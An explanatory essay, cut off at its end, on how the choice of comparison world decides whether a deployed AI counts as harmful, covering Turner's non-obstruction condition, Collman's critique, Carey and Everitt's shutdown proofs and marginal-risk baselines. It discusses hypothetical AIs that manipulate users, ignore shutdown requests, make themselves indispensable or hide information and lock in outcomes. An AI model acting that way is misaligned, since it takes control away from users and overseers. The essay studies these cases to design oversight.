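# Choosing the comparison world when judging whether a deployed AI does harm

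## What a comparison world is and where the dispute began

A comparison world, or baseline, is the actual or imagined state of affairs against which someone judges the effects of an action. Any claim that a deployed AI system does harm relies on one, because "harmful" means that things go worse with the system than they would otherwise. Speakers often don't specify what they mean by "otherwise".

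Suppose a city hands its traffic lights to an AI system, and over the next year the average commute rises from 30 minutes to 33. A commuter who remembers last year concludes that the system made things worse. A traffic engineer estimates that new housing would have pushed the average to 36 minutes under the old lights, and concludes that the system saved commuters an average of three minutes. They agree on every measurement but disagree about which world to compare the measurements with, so further study of the traffic lights will not settle their dispute.

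The choice is harder for advanced AI because other developers keep releasing systems, so the world without a given AI also keeps changing. The loss may also be general, with people finding it a little harder to get anything they want but suffering no single identifiable injury. In 2020 and 2021, Alex Turner and Joe Collman, two researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want), argued over the choice of baseline in a setting simple enough to write in symbols.

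### Attainable utility and Turner's condition

Turner's essay of 21 November 2020 tried to explain why anyone should want a *corrigible* AI, by which he meant one that lets people correct it and does not manipulate them. He argued that because people do not know exactly what they want, they have reason to build an AI that leaves many goals within their reach, including goals they do not currently hold. To make this precise, he used a measure of a person's ability to achieve a given goal from his earlier essay, *Attainable Utility Theory*.

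A human and an AI play a game, making moves until they reach one of several endings. A goal is a *payoff function*, a rule that assigns each ending a number, with higher numbers for endings that serve the goal better. The *human policy function*, written pol(P), takes a goal P and returns the plan the person would follow to pursue it. If P is painting walls blue, pol(P) is the person's best plan for painting walls blue. *Attainable utility* is the payoff the person can expect if they follow that plan from a particular point in the game, given how the AI behaves.

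Turner's illustration is a small game. The human moves first and either leaves the AI off or switches it on. With the AI off, the human chooses between two endings, donuts and dogs. With the AI on, the AI chooses between those two and a third, pancakes, which the human cannot reach alone. Suppose this AI always chooses pancakes. A person who rates dogs at 10, donuts at 4 and pancakes at 0 (the ratings are invented) has an attainable utility of 10 with the AI off and 0 with it on. For someone who rates pancakes at 10, donuts at 4 and dogs at 0, switching the AI on raises attainable utility from 4 to 10. In both cases the person's preferences make no difference once the AI is running, so whether the result is good depends entirely on whether the designers happened to build in the right ending.

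Turner called an AI *non-obstructive* with respect to a set of goals S if it meets this condition:

$$V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on} \mid \text{AI policy}) \;\ge\; V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off} \mid \text{AI policy}) \quad \text{for every goal } P \text{ in } S$$

Here V is attainable utility, the subscript is the goal used to score the ending, and the superscript is the plan the person follows. The inequality means that, for every goal in the set, a person pursuing that goal can expect to do at least as well with the AI switched on as with it off. The "off" on the right-hand side is the comparison world, and most of the later argument is about that term.

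He allowed the inequality to fail by a small amount ε, so that trivial losses do not count. He counted payoffs only over a limited period, such as a year, before another transformative AI system changes the world again. The set S leaves out silly goals, such as the goal that nobody ever activates an AI, which every AI obstructs. Strictly, the condition should also hold at later points in the game, not only at activation.

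Turner plots attainable utility across a range of goals and calls the resulting curve the attainable utility landscape. He drew it as nearly flat for a world with the AI off, because people there can do a fair number of different things if they try. An AI that only makes paperclips produces a tall spike at the goal of having paperclips and values near zero almost everywhere else. An AI that gives people resources and leaves the decisions to them raises the whole curve, and it satisfies the condition even if nobody can correct the AI. In this dispute, people's *autonomy* means their ability to steer the future toward whichever goals they turn out to have. A landscape that is high across a broad range of goals represents a lot of autonomy.

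The condition concerns only results, so the AI's intentions don't matter and it need not have a goal. Turner accepted that this leads to some odd verdicts. A friendly AI counts as obstructive if switching it on sets off a nuclear bomb through some freak chain of events. And if an unfriendly AI is about to arrive and doom everyone anyway, an AI that kills everyone first counts as non-obstructive. He mentioned this second case in passing, but it already raises the difficulty about baselines.

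The person's competence matters too, because pol(P) describes what they would do. Switching on a paperclip maximizer might change very little for superhumanly intelligent people, since they could work around it. Turner conceded that nobody can compute pol(P) for real people. He offered non-obstruction as a way to think about what makes an AI safe to switch on, and said explicitly that it was not a rule for an AI to follow when choosing actions.

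### A formal version

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formalised the idea so that claims about it can be proved. In their model an AI acts, a human may then ask it to shut down, and the AI acts again, obeying or not. The AI is non-obstructive if the human's expected utility is at least what shutdown would give, and remains so under each of a list of changes to the human's values and behaviour. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. One version manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but has worked out the user's values well enough to shut down whenever shutdown is the better outcome. Under the user's actual values, the user does at least as well as with shutdown, so a test using only those values would miss the loss of control. For a user who simply wants the chatbot to obey, expected utility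 is −1, against 0 for shutdown, so the chatbot is obstructive.

They also proved that an AI is non-obstructive, across all changes that do not make the human less watchful, if and only if it always shuts down on request and ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever shutdown looks better given the information available to the human. This result supports Turner's claim that non-obstruction is a large part of what people want from corrigibility.

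The same model has a loophole because shutdown comes after the AI has already acted. An AI can make itself indispensable, so that switching it off would do damage, and then compare well with a switched-off world that it has made worse. To close the loophole, Carey and Everitt add a separate requirement, which they call caution, that shutting the AI down must not leave the human below a neutral level of expected utility. Turner's comparison avoids this problem because it is made at the moment of activation, before the AI has done anything. "Off" can therefore mean that the AI was never started or that it was stopped partway through, and whether an AI passes may depend on which meaning is used.

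Measures of this kind are still in use. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a metric of human power based on people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The AI needs a model of how people behave given each goal they might have, but it doesn't need to know what anyone currently wants. Turner's pol(P) serves the same purpose as that model.

### Collman's critique and Turner's reply

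In a critique of Turner's essay, Collman accepted the worry about AIs that leave people able to reach only a few goals, but he questioned treating the world with the AI off as a neutral baseline. He argued that people in that world may already be heading for some narrow goal by mistake, and that a rule forbidding any loss on any goal would protect the mistake. One reader of the critique noticed that Turner seemed to be imagining a world without AI, while Collman was imagining a world without this particular AI, where other AIs might well be running.

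Turner doubted that the switched-off world would be as lopsided as Collman supposed. He agreed that matching it was a low bar and that a good AI should do much better. He then raised an objection to his own condition that he thought was stronger. Suppose the people who decide against activating one AI go on to activate a second, which destroys the world whatever their goals are, so that nearly anything looks harmless by comparison. Turner thought this a silly baseline for conceptual analysis, and told a story to explain what he would use instead.

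Someone deploys a system that maximizes clicks on advertisements. Everyone's attainable utility drops a little, because steering the world toward ad clicks competes with most other things people might want. More click maximizers follow. None makes a dramatic difference on its own, but by the end things are bad whether or not the latest one is running. Then someone switches on a weak AI that is aligned with human interests. It barely helps, but it still counts as non-obstructive because the test compares switching it on with leaving it off in a world that the click maximizers have already damaged. Turner added that the same AI might have helped far more in the original world, since people find it harder to steer the world their way when other systems are already steering it elsewhere.

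Turner concluded that the right comparison is with the "baseline state of affairs (e.g. early 21st century)", and acknowledged that his essay had not made this point. He changed the right-hand side of the inequality from attainable utility with the AI off to attainable utility at an earlier time. He also anticipated the reply that if nobody had deployed the click maximizers, somebody might have deployed something else just as bad, in which case the maximizers would hardly have left anyone worse off. He dismissed this as the choice of a conceptually bad baseline. Collman thought the crux was instead whether people can be trusted to pursue their own goals without catastrophic error.

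### The story with numbers

Between them, the two men had raised three comparison worlds. The *not-deployed baseline* is the world in which this AI stays off and everything else is left as it is. The *fixed historical baseline* is the world as it was at a chosen earlier time, such as the early 21st century. The *replacement baseline* is the world in which this AI stays off and another party's system takes its place.

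The figures below are invented, since Turner's story contains none. They assume that attainable utility is the same for every goal, so one number can describe the whole landscape. Suppose that number was 100 in the early 21st century and five click maximizers have since lowered it to 60. A company could now switch on either the weak aligned AI, which would raise the number to 62, or a sixth click maximizer, which would lower it to 57. If the company switches on neither, a rival may release a worse click maximizer, which would lower the number to 50.

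| System the company switches on | Attainable utility afterwards | Against the not-deployed baseline (60) | Against the fixed historical baseline (100) | Against the replacement baseline (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak aligned AI | 62 | +2 | −38 | +12 |
| The company's own sixth click maximizer | 57 | −3 | −43 | +7 |

Each row describes one world, and the baseline in each column determines whether the AI counts as doing harm or good in it. The company's click maximizer does harm compared with the not-deployed and historical baselines, but does good compared with the replacement baseline. The aligned AI improves on the world its developers found, but people are still far worse off than they were in the early 21st century.

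The gap between the two systems, however, is 5 points in every column, because each column subtracts the same amount from both. A company that only needs to choose between the two can ignore the baseline. The baseline matters for yes-or-no questions, such as whether to deploy at all, whether a system has passed a safety test, or whether anyone has grounds for complaint.

With these figures, only the not-deployed baseline gives the two systems different signs. Against the historical baseline both fail, as would any system that did not add at least 40 points by itself. Against the replacement baseline both pass. But the not-deployed column omits the fall from 100 to 60, which is by far the largest change in the story and the reason Turner told it. The −38 in the aligned AI's row combines that earlier loss of 40 points, caused by the five click maximizers, with a gain of 2 from the AI under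 judgment.

Turner's original inequality does not specify whether "off" is worth 60 or 50 here. If "off" means whatever would really happen, and the rival is waiting, then it is worth 50 and the company's click maximizer satisfies the condition. His limit of a year or so excludes rivals who would arrive later, but not one who is ready to release next month. This is why the not-deployed and replacement baselines have separate names, even though the company does nothing in both.

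Giving every goal the same value also hides that Turner's condition fails if any one goal in the set loses more than ε, however much the others gain. Real goals would each need their own row.

### Marginal and absolute risk

AI companies face the same choice when they assess the dangers of a new model, and they use their own terms for it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines *marginal risk* as a difference in risk relative to a baseline, and *absolute risk* as the total amount of risk. If the yearly chance of some disaster is 3 in 1,000 without a model and 4 in 1,000 with it (invented figures again), the marginal risk is 1 in 1,000 and the absolute risk is 4 in 1,000. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns against converting this difference into a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5%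 rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Higher risk is worse and higher attainable utility is better, so a positive marginal risk corresponds to a negative entry in the table, but the structure is otherwise the same. The baselines that Williams and colleagues list include the models available in some earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Alaga and Chen, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), sort the options into two types. A *pre-AI baseline* is a fixed historical baseline that contains no modern AI systems, only the technology of 2023, for instance. A *post-AI baseline* includes the riskiest models already available. It is close to the not-deployed baseline, since those models remain in the world whether or not the company releases a new one. The replacement baseline also appears in this literature. *Risk thresholds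 for frontier AI* says it is unclear whether a risk estimate should account for systems that competitors are expected to release.

Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' published safety policies and found that the policies do not consistently specify which type of baseline they use. The timing of the choice also matters, because a company that measured first and picked its baseline afterwards could use the figures in the table to defend or condemn either system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the setting of criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before anyone identifies or analyses particular risks.

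## Comparing with the world in which this AI stays off

A developer who has to choose a baseline before measuring anything will probably think first of leaving the new system off, because whether to turn it on is the decision it faces. The company in Turner's story can decide whether to switch on one more system, but it cannot undo the click maximizers that other firms have released or take anyone back to the early 21st century. Comparing the world with its system on to the world with it off shows the company what its decision changes.

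The not-deployed baseline also separates one system's effects from everyone else's. Whatever happens in both worlds cancels out, much as a bad winter cancels out in a drug trial because it affects the treated patients and the control group alike. Turner counted pocket calculators, and the AI systems of 2020, as non-obstructive. With this baseline it is easy to see why a calculator qualifies, since switching one on takes nothing away from anybody, even if the world is getting worse for other reasons.

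Collman gave another argument for the baseline while criticising Turner's use of it. He wrote that a world in which one particular system is off may be hard to calculate but is conceptually simple. He contrasted it with a world in which nothing ever becomes powerful enough to push the future hard toward some human goal. It is unclear what such a world would have to leave out, because people who kept improving their own biology and connecting their minds more closely might become that powerful without AI. Collman thought that if the aim is for an AI to beat some moderate level of attainable utility across all goals, it would be better to state that level directly than to look for an imaginary history that produces it.

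### What is still running when this AI is off

Turner's donuts-and-dogs game contains a single AI, so switching it off leaves a world with no AI. Outside the game, switching off one system leaves all the others running. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, noticed that Turner had used the first world as the comparison and Collman the second. He thought Collman's choice was more realistic if several groups are building powerful systems. The choice changes the shape of the landscape. People without any powerful AI can make moderate progress toward most goals, which gives the nearly flat curve that Turner drew. People surrounded by other powerful systems may find a few goals very easy and the rest almost out of reach.

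Collman argued that a stipulation that "off" means a world without powerful AI would not hold for long. Suppose a developer tests system X against that baseline, and X passes. X then allows another group to build system Y, which serves only a narrow set of human goals, because even a world with Y is better than the baseline. Y makes changes that people cannot reverse. Turner's condition is also supposed to hold at later points in the game, and by now Y's changes would remain if someone switched X off. That world is excellent for the people whose goals Y serves, so X has to uphold Y's changes or shut itself down, even if it has the power to undo them.

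A commenter on Turner's original essay also pointed out that when an AI fails to start, people may well reboot it or switch on a very similar one. The switched-off world then contains nearly the same AI as the switched-on world, so the comparison shows almost no difference whatever the AI does. The second AI's own switched-off world may contain a third AI, and so on until the people in these imagined worlds give up and do something else.

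Turner replied that he meant the switched-off world to be read with some common sense. He was asking what the designers could reasonably achieve if they pursued their goals using their own power. He suggested limiting the imagined effort to about a month to keep other disasters out of the comparison. His essay had used a year for a similar reason.

A time limit reduces the ambiguity somewhat. If no other major system is due before the limit expires, a world without this AI is nearly the same as a world without new AI, and it no longer matters which one "off" refers to. But the limit also excludes harms that develop slowly. A system might make everyone's work easier for two years while they lose skills that they will badly need in the third. It would pass with a limit of a month or a year but might fail with a limit of five years. When developers release new systems every few months, a limit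 that excludes every rival has to be very short.

### Accidents

A comparison between two whole worlds counts every difference between them, including those nobody intended or could have foreseen. This explains Turner's odd verdict that the friendly AI whose activation happens to set off a nuclear bomb is obstructive, even though it meant well and did nothing a reasonable observer would call careless.

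Turner accepted the verdict because he was defining a property of the AI's actual impact. He distinguished this from an intent version, in which an AI is non-obstructive if it *tries* not to reduce what people can attain. The friendly AI passes the intent version and fails the impact version. An AI with bad intentions could do the reverse through luck. (The case in which humanity is already doomed with the AI off exploits the same feature, and belongs with the replacement baseline.)

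How much the bomb matters depends on when someone makes the comparison. V in Turner's inequality is an expected payoff, an average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Before activation, the operator might put the chance of this chain of events at one in a billion. Even if the explosion would wipe out all attainable utility, a chance that small lowers the average by only a billionth, which is within any sensible ε. After the explosion, the probability is 1 and the loss is total. An operator deciding whether to press the switch can only use the earlier figure, while an investigator asking whether the AI left people worse off will use the later one and may still want to judge separately whether anyone was to blame.

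### What the theorems guarantee

Turner proposed his condition without proving anything about it. Carey and Everitt supplied the proofs, using a comparison world in which the AI shuts down after its first action and the effects of that action remain. Shutdown must also include any systems the AI has created, so an AI cannot comply by stopping itself while those systems keep running.

They build their guarantees from three properties. An AI is *obedient* if it is certain to shut down when the human asks:

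$$P(S=0 \mid \text{do}(H=0)) = 1$$

Here S = 0 means that the AI has shut down, and H = 0 means that the human has requested shutdown. The "do" means that we suppose the human makes the request, whether or not they ever would. An AI that would ignore the request therefore fails even if it has charmed its user into never making it.

The human is *vigilant* if they request shutdown whenever they need to:

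$$E[U \mid \text{what the human can observe}] < E[U_{S=0} \mid \text{what the human can observe}] \;\Rightarrow\; H=0$$

U is the human's utility, and U with the subscript S = 0 is their utility if the AI shuts down. When the left-hand side is smaller, the human can expect to do worse by letting the AI continue, and a vigilant human asks it to stop. A human who asks too often is still vigilant. Vigilance is a property of the human, but an AI can stop the human from being vigilant by lying or hiding information, so Carey and Everitt require the AI to *ensure* vigilance.

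The remaining property is caution, with the neutral level of utility after shutdown now set at zero. Carey and Everitt call an AI *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. They prove that every such AI satisfies

$$E[U] \;\ge\; E[U_{S=0}] \;\ge\; 0$$

The left-hand inequality follows from dividing situations by what the human can see. Where continuing looks worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks for shutdown and the obedient AI complies, so the human gets the shutdown utility. Everywhere else, continuing is at least as good as stopping. On average over all situations, the human therefore does at least as well as with shutdown. The right-hand inequality is the definition of caution. Together, the two inequalities guarantee that the AI does not harm the user, meaning that the user's expected utility never falls below the neutral level.

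The chatbot example shows that some of the properties can hold without the others. In Carey and Everitt's equations, a user is equally likely to enjoy or dislike the conversation. If the chatbot keeps talking, the user gains 1 if they enjoy it and loses 1 if they don't, and shutdown is worth 0. Without manipulation, the user requests shutdown exactly when they dislike the conversation, and manipulation reverses the request. The table shows four ways the chatbot could behave. Carey and Everitt discuss the top and bottom rows, and the middle two follow from the same equations.

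| What the chatbot does | Obedient? | User vigilant? | User's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not manipulate, and obeys | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Manipulates, and obeys | Yes | No | −1/2 |
| Does not manipulate, and never shuts down | No | Yes | 0 |
| Manipulates, and does the opposite of what the user asks | No | Yes | 1/2 |

On average, three of the four chatbots do at least as well as shutdown, including one that cannot be turned off. The user in the bottom row counts as vigilant only because the chatbot will do what they need no matter what they request.

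Non-obstruction rules out both disobedient chatbots because it repeats the comparison for users with other values. The researcher Michael Dennis had conjectured that an AI might have to be corrigible to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt's theorem that non-obstruction requires obedience and vigilance partly confirms this. They prove it by taking any AI that falls short and constructing a possible user for whom the shortfall is arbitrarily harmful. The standard is severe, because an AI fails if it lapses in vigilance even once, or if it would ignore a request that nobody ever makes.

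This gives separate guarantees for harm and for autonomy. To prevent harm, it is enough for the AI to be cautious and to stop whenever the user needs it to, whether or not they ask. Carey and Everitt call an AI that stops in this way *shutdown aligned*, a term that covers the manipulative chatbot in the bottom row. Only obedience and vigilance protect the user's autonomy, meaning their ability to change their mind and still do as well as they would if the AI were shut down.

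Both guarantees concern overall expected utility, so they allow manipulation that comes with a benefit. Carey and Everitt's example is an AI that cures cancer while manipulating the user into giving it more computing power. The guarantees also hold only for a particular human interacting with a particular AI. Vigilance and caution are defined using the human's true utility function, which designers don't know, and if they did know it, they could have the AI maximise it. Shutdown also needs a definition, because abruptly stopping a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and stopping a system that has handed its work to other agents may achieve nothing.

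The neutral level also raises the baseline question again. Carey and Everitt note that one can shift any utility scale so that zero marks whatever level one requires. If zero is the utility the human could have expected had the AI never started, requiring caution leads to something close to Turner's comparison at the moment of activation. If zero is lower, an AI can leave damage after it shuts down and still count as cautious.

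More recent work tries to train AIs to obey. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 paper, scores each action by how well it would have served the AI's original goal if the AI had rejected all updates to that goal, so accepting an update does not lower the AI's score. In simple navigation puzzles and with language models writing code, the resulting systems accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and they still performed well when no update came. The method still relies on someone noticing when the AI should be shut down or given a new goal.

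### How the condition can protect a mistake

Carey and Everitt's theorems compare an AI with shutdown but don't establish whether the switched-off world is good. Collman's objection concerns that world. He wrote that nobody would be worried about AI if people remained equally poor at achieving every goal. The worry is that people will become extremely good at achieving whatever they aim at, and will aim at the wrong thing. He therefore expected that people in the switched-off world would already be extremely good at achieving some goals they had pursued by mistake.

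Some of those spikes would be at goals that nobody has, such as filling the world with paperclips. The set S leaves such goals out, so the condition doesn't protect them. The problem arises when a spike falls inside S, and designers who want to protect many possible goals have reason to make S broad. Collman's deliberately silly example is a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. Suppose that, with this AI off, people release some other system too early and it builds that utopia permanently. Almost everyone comes to regret it, but someone whose goal was the hairstyle utopia does extremely well.

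A non-obstructive AI must leave that enthusiast at least as well off as the mistake would have. It may help everyone else only in ways that meet this condition, so it can't warn people, who would then cancel the project. Canceling it would be better for nearly every goal in S but worse for one.

Collman also described a less fanciful case. People do not yet know whether they want P or Q, and the two goals look the same to them. Their current plan is ideal for Q but achieves only 40% of what is possible for P. The AI knows of another plan that works 99% as well for Q and far better for P. Anyone unsure of their goal would want to hear about it. But telling them would probably lower attainable utility for Q by 1%, so an AI held strictly to the condition must not tell them.

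Silence might not be enough, because people could discover the mistake on their own. The condition also applies at every later moment. Once people knew better, the AI would have to either obstruct them or let them give up the hairstyle utopia. Giving it up would leave the enthusiast worse off than in the original switched-off world. Collman saw one way for the AI to satisfy the condition throughout, which was to make the utopia, or a slightly improved version of it, irreversible while people were still heading there of their own accord. Switching the AI off would then never help anyone with any goal. The AI would act early because it could predict that people would change their minds.

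He traced the problem to the demand that every goal do at least as well as before. Economists call a change that makes nobody worse off and somebody better off a *Pareto improvement*. Collman's illustration lists the change in attainable utility for each goal in turn:

$$(+1,\, 0,\, \ldots,\, 0) \quad \text{against} \quad (-1,\, +10,\, \ldots,\, +10)$$

Strict non-obstruction allows the first outcome and rules out the second. With ten goals in the list, the average gain is 0.1 in the first and 8.9 in the second. Collman thought that giving an AI an incentive to choose this way was likely to cause trouble with almost any baseline. The objection therefore applies to the words "for every goal" in Turner's inequality at least as much as to the switched-off world on its right-hand side.

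Dropping those words has its own dangers. Collman first suggested that the AI should maximise attainable utility summed across all the goals, but later added that this missed the point because it looks nothing like corrigibility. A sum would also approve of (−80, +10, ..., +10), again with ten goals, because the total is +10, even though someone who has the first goal loses 80 points. The requirement to improve on every goal is meant to protect that person, and anyone who doesn't know their own goals might be that person.

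Collman also tried a baseline in which the AI is off but people know everything it knows. The AI would have to do at least as well as these people would, for every goal. Informed people would not build the hairstyle utopia by accident, so the AI would have no reason to hide information to protect that mistake. He gave up this baseline too, because it assumes people are more competent than they are. An AI could set things up so that people flourish if they act as well as the imaginary informed people would, but suffer arbitrarily bad consequences, and get the blame, if they fall even slightly short.

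### How likely the mistake is

Turner agreed that non-obstruction protects any spikes that the switched-off world already contains, but he doubted that there would be many. Each point on the landscape shows how well people would do if they had a particular goal and tried their hardest to achieve it. A tall spike at the hairstyle utopia with low ground all around it would mean that people arrive at that utopia whatever they were aiming for. Turner found this a little weird, because civilisation would have to be good enough at alignment to avoid outright catastrophe but bad enough to end up with the hairstyles every time.

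Shimi also accepted that people might aim at the wrong goals, but did not see why they should favour some wrong goals over others. If every goal of similar difficulty had its own spike, the landscape would be flat again. Collman answered that this would take a miraculous coincidence, because all the mistakes would have to be about equally serious. He conceded that a single spike affecting the whole of S was unlikely, and expected many smaller ones, each covering a group of similar goals. A plan might leave out something that has some value for nearly all the goals in a group but none for one of them. People would then serve that one goal extremely well, and might discover too late that their own goal was one of the others.

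Turner and Collman disagreed about pol(P), the plan that people follow when they have goal P. Turner thought people's plans were reasonable for the goals that matter. His example was an AI that gives people a lot of money and then shuts off, which should help both someone pursuing a goal and someone pursuing its exact opposite. Collman replied with a case in which the person pursuing the opposite goal uses software that accidentally drops the minus sign. Extra money then makes things worse for that person, because it pays for more of what they are trying to prevent. The AI could help by asking everyone to wait while somebody fixes the software, but strict non-obstruction forbids this because the delay makes the other person worse off.

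Neither of them had evidence about how often people with powerful tools make mistakes of this kind. Turner's time limit also matters more here than either of them said. If the comparison stops after a year, a utopia that takes twenty years to build creates no spike, and the AI has nothing to protect. The objection is strongest for long comparisons, which are needed to detect slow harms.

### The 98% tolerance

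The two men did agree on a repair. Turner's original condition already allowed an unspecified small loss ε. After they had talked, Collman added a note to his critique accepting that a small margin would deal with the likely cases, and giving a figure as an example. With the AI on, people must have at least 98% of the attainable utility they would have with it off, for every goal in the set:

$$V_P(\text{on}) \;\ge\; 0.98 \times V_P(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every goal } P \text{ in } S$$

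Collman thought this was sufficient because it leaves time to think. Suppose people would rush into a narrow goal if the AI stayed off. An AI that persuaded them to reflect for a few thousand years first would set the narrow goal back, perhaps by quite a lot in absolute terms, but probably by less than 2% of everything the future could hold. The AI could therefore warn people about the hairstyle utopia and mention the plan that works 99% as well for Q.

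The margin does not resolve every case. If the better plan worked only 97% as well for Q, the AI would again have to keep quiet, however much P stood to gain. Collman's (−1, +10, ..., +10) passes if the first goal started at 50 or more and fails if it started lower, because losing one point from 50 leaves exactly 98%. Percentages are also meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. Adding 10,000 to every payoff for a goal does not change which outcomes are better or by how much, but a fall from 100 to 50 becomes one from 10,100 to 10,050, which is within the tolerance.

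Collman wanted a way to calculate the margin that a given set of goals requires. He did not much mind whether the answer was 0.01% or 0.001%, but an answer of 80% would mean something strange was going on. Neither he nor Turner supplied the calculation, so 98% remains an illustration. That figure also applies to one system at a time, so each system in a long series could use up the allowance.

### A way of thinking or a rule for the AI

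Turner's more general reply was that Collman had treated a way of thinking as a rule for the AI to follow. He compared the condition to Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move and are not a plan for reaching the moon. He added that if people's own plans are terrible, even an AI they can freely correct will not lead to good outcomes, so bad plans are not a problem specific to non-obstruction.

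This disposes of the most alarming part of the objection. An AI locks in the hairstyle utopia early only if something makes it aim at satisfying the condition. An AI built in some other way, which people merely describe as obstructive or non-obstructive afterwards, has no such reason. (Training an AI to stay close to a baseline does give it one, which is a separate problem.)

Collman still objected. He replied that the condition, whatever one calls it, has to rule some things out, including an AI that gives people information they would be glad to have. He was right that Turner's reply does not change this verdict. A regulator who used strict non-obstruction as a test for deployment would reject the AI that tells people about the better plan and approve an otherwise identical one that stays silent, even though neither AI knew about the test.

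## Comparing with a fixed earlier time, such as the early 21st century

People lose very little if a 2% tolerance is used once. But if the comparison world is always the world just before the latest deployment, every new system may cause another 2% loss. Twenty-five systems in a row could each leave people with 98% of the attainable utility they had just before it was deployed. Each would pass the test that Turner and Collman agreed on, but together they would reduce a starting level of 100 to about 60. Measured against the original 100, the second system would already fail, because it would leave people with about 96.

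Turner argued for a fixed historical baseline because a baseline that moves with each deployment leaves out the autonomy that people have already lost. He saw this as an instance of a more general problem, that what is true of each part may not be true of the whole, so a group of corrigible AIs may not be corrigible as a group. He compared this to probability theory, where variables can be independent in pairs without all being independent together. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and the three variables are how the first lands, how the second lands, and whether they match. Knowing one doesn't help predict either of the others, but any two determine the third. Examining only pairs would miss this connection, just as comparing each AI only with the world it enters may miss what the AIs do jointly.

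In 1995 the biologist Daniel Pauly described the same worry in fisheries science and called it *shifting baseline syndrome*. Each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its careers as normal and measures later losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk further, and it treats the smaller stocks as normal. Even if nobody lies or miscounts, the scientists end up with poor reference points for judging how far the stocks have fallen and how far they should recover.

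The baseline Pauly described shifted because people retired and their successors did not know what the sea had been like. An AI developer can deliberately write a moving baseline into its policy. When new models come out every few months, that baseline can move far while everyone involved still remembers where it started.

### Grading the world and grading the AI

Turner proposed comparing deploying the AI with the baseline state of affairs. That can mean two things, and he did not distinguish them.

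One way to use the earlier world is to *grade the world*, by comparing it with today's world, where the AI is running. In the click-maximizer story, this means comparing the weak aligned AI's 62 with the original 100. The other is to *grade the AI*, by imagining it in the earlier world and asking whether it would have made people there better off. Turner's remark that the aligned AI might have helped far more in the original world suggests this reading. Suppose it would have raised 100 to 110, because no click maximizers would have been working against it.

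Write W₀ for the earlier world and W₁ for today's world without the new AI. For each goal P, the two tests are

$$\text{grading the world: } V_P(W_1 + \text{AI}) \ge V_P(W_0)$$

$$\text{grading the AI: } V_P(W_0 + \text{AI}) \ge V_P(W_0)$$

With the not-deployed baseline, W₁ would be on both sides of the comparison. The table applies the two tests to three systems, again with invented figures. The third system is a filter that blocks the click maximizers' advertisements.

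| System | Today's world with the system | Grading the world | Earlier world with the system | Grading the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak aligned AI | 62 | −38 | 110 | +10 |
| Sixth click maximizer | 57 | −43 | 92 | −8 |
| Advertisement filter | 75 | −25 | 99 | −1 |

Grading the world fails all three systems. This result fairly describes how much people have lost, but a regulator who used this method as a test for deployment would keep out the aligned AI and the filter and leave everyone at 60. Grading the AI distinguishes the aligned AI from the click maximizer but wrongly fails the filter. The filter would help people today more than either of the other systems, but in the earlier world it has almost nothing to block and slightly slows everyone's browsing.

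Grading the world against a fixed baseline can also be too lenient, because it can hide a decline that starts from above the baseline. Suppose medicine and rising incomes had raised attainable utility from 100 in the early 21st century to 130, and a click maximizer then lowered it to 127. The world would still be 27 points above the baseline, so the click maximizer would pass, even though it made everyone worse off and would have done the same in the earlier world.

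European transport regulation has a principle that avoids this, called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". As Williams and colleagues explain, it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This baseline also moves, but if everyone follows the rule it can only move toward greater safety, whereas Turner's objection is to baselines that can get worse.

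### How each model can look safe while the total risk grows

Alaga and Chen make a parallel argument about risk in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. With a post-AI baseline, each model a company releases may become part of the baseline for the next. Alaga and Chen warn that each model may then appear incrementally safe while the cumulative risk from AI development becomes unacceptable.

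For example, suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 10 in 10,000 with pre-AI tools, and a developer will not release a model that raises the chance by more than 10 in 10,000 over its baseline. Each new model is slightly more capable than any before it and adds 4 in 10,000 to the risk from the models already available. If the developer uses a post-AI baseline, it measures an increase of 4 each time and releases every model. After ten releases, the chance of an attack has risen to 50 in 10,000, five times the original figure. If the developer uses the pre-AI baseline, it measures increases of 4, 8 and 12 for the first three models, so the third is over the limit.

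Developers' policies do not consistently specify the type of baseline, so an announcement that a new model adds little risk is ambiguous. The comparison could be with a search engine or with the most dangerous model already on the market.

Ziosi and colleagues share this concern, crediting Alaga and Chen with the point that shifting baselines may let absolute risk rise undetected across the industry. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new language model with other available models could be useful, but warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. It objects most strongly to a developer justifying the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, by comparing it with the developer's previous open-weight release. *Risk thresholds for frontier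 AI* also asks whether a baseline that includes current AI should include a company's own systems or only its competitors'. If its own systems count, a company can make its next model look safer by releasing a dangerous one first.

These arguments are about what moving baselines allow. They don't establish that total risk is already unacceptable, and Alaga and Chen describe the danger as potential.

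They recommend that developers state whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Even a company that always uses a pre-AI baseline needs the advice about aggregate risk, because comparing a model with pre-AI tools measures the risk from that model, not the total risk in the world. In the example, that test catches the third model because it can do everything the earlier models could and more. Suppose ten companies each release a model of the same ability. Each adds 4 in 10,000 when a tester compares it with pre-AI tools, so all ten pass. If more models mean more people with access to dangerous help, the total could rise well above 14 in 10,000 without any individual test showing it, so someone has to estimate the total risk with all ten models available.

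### Policies that name a year

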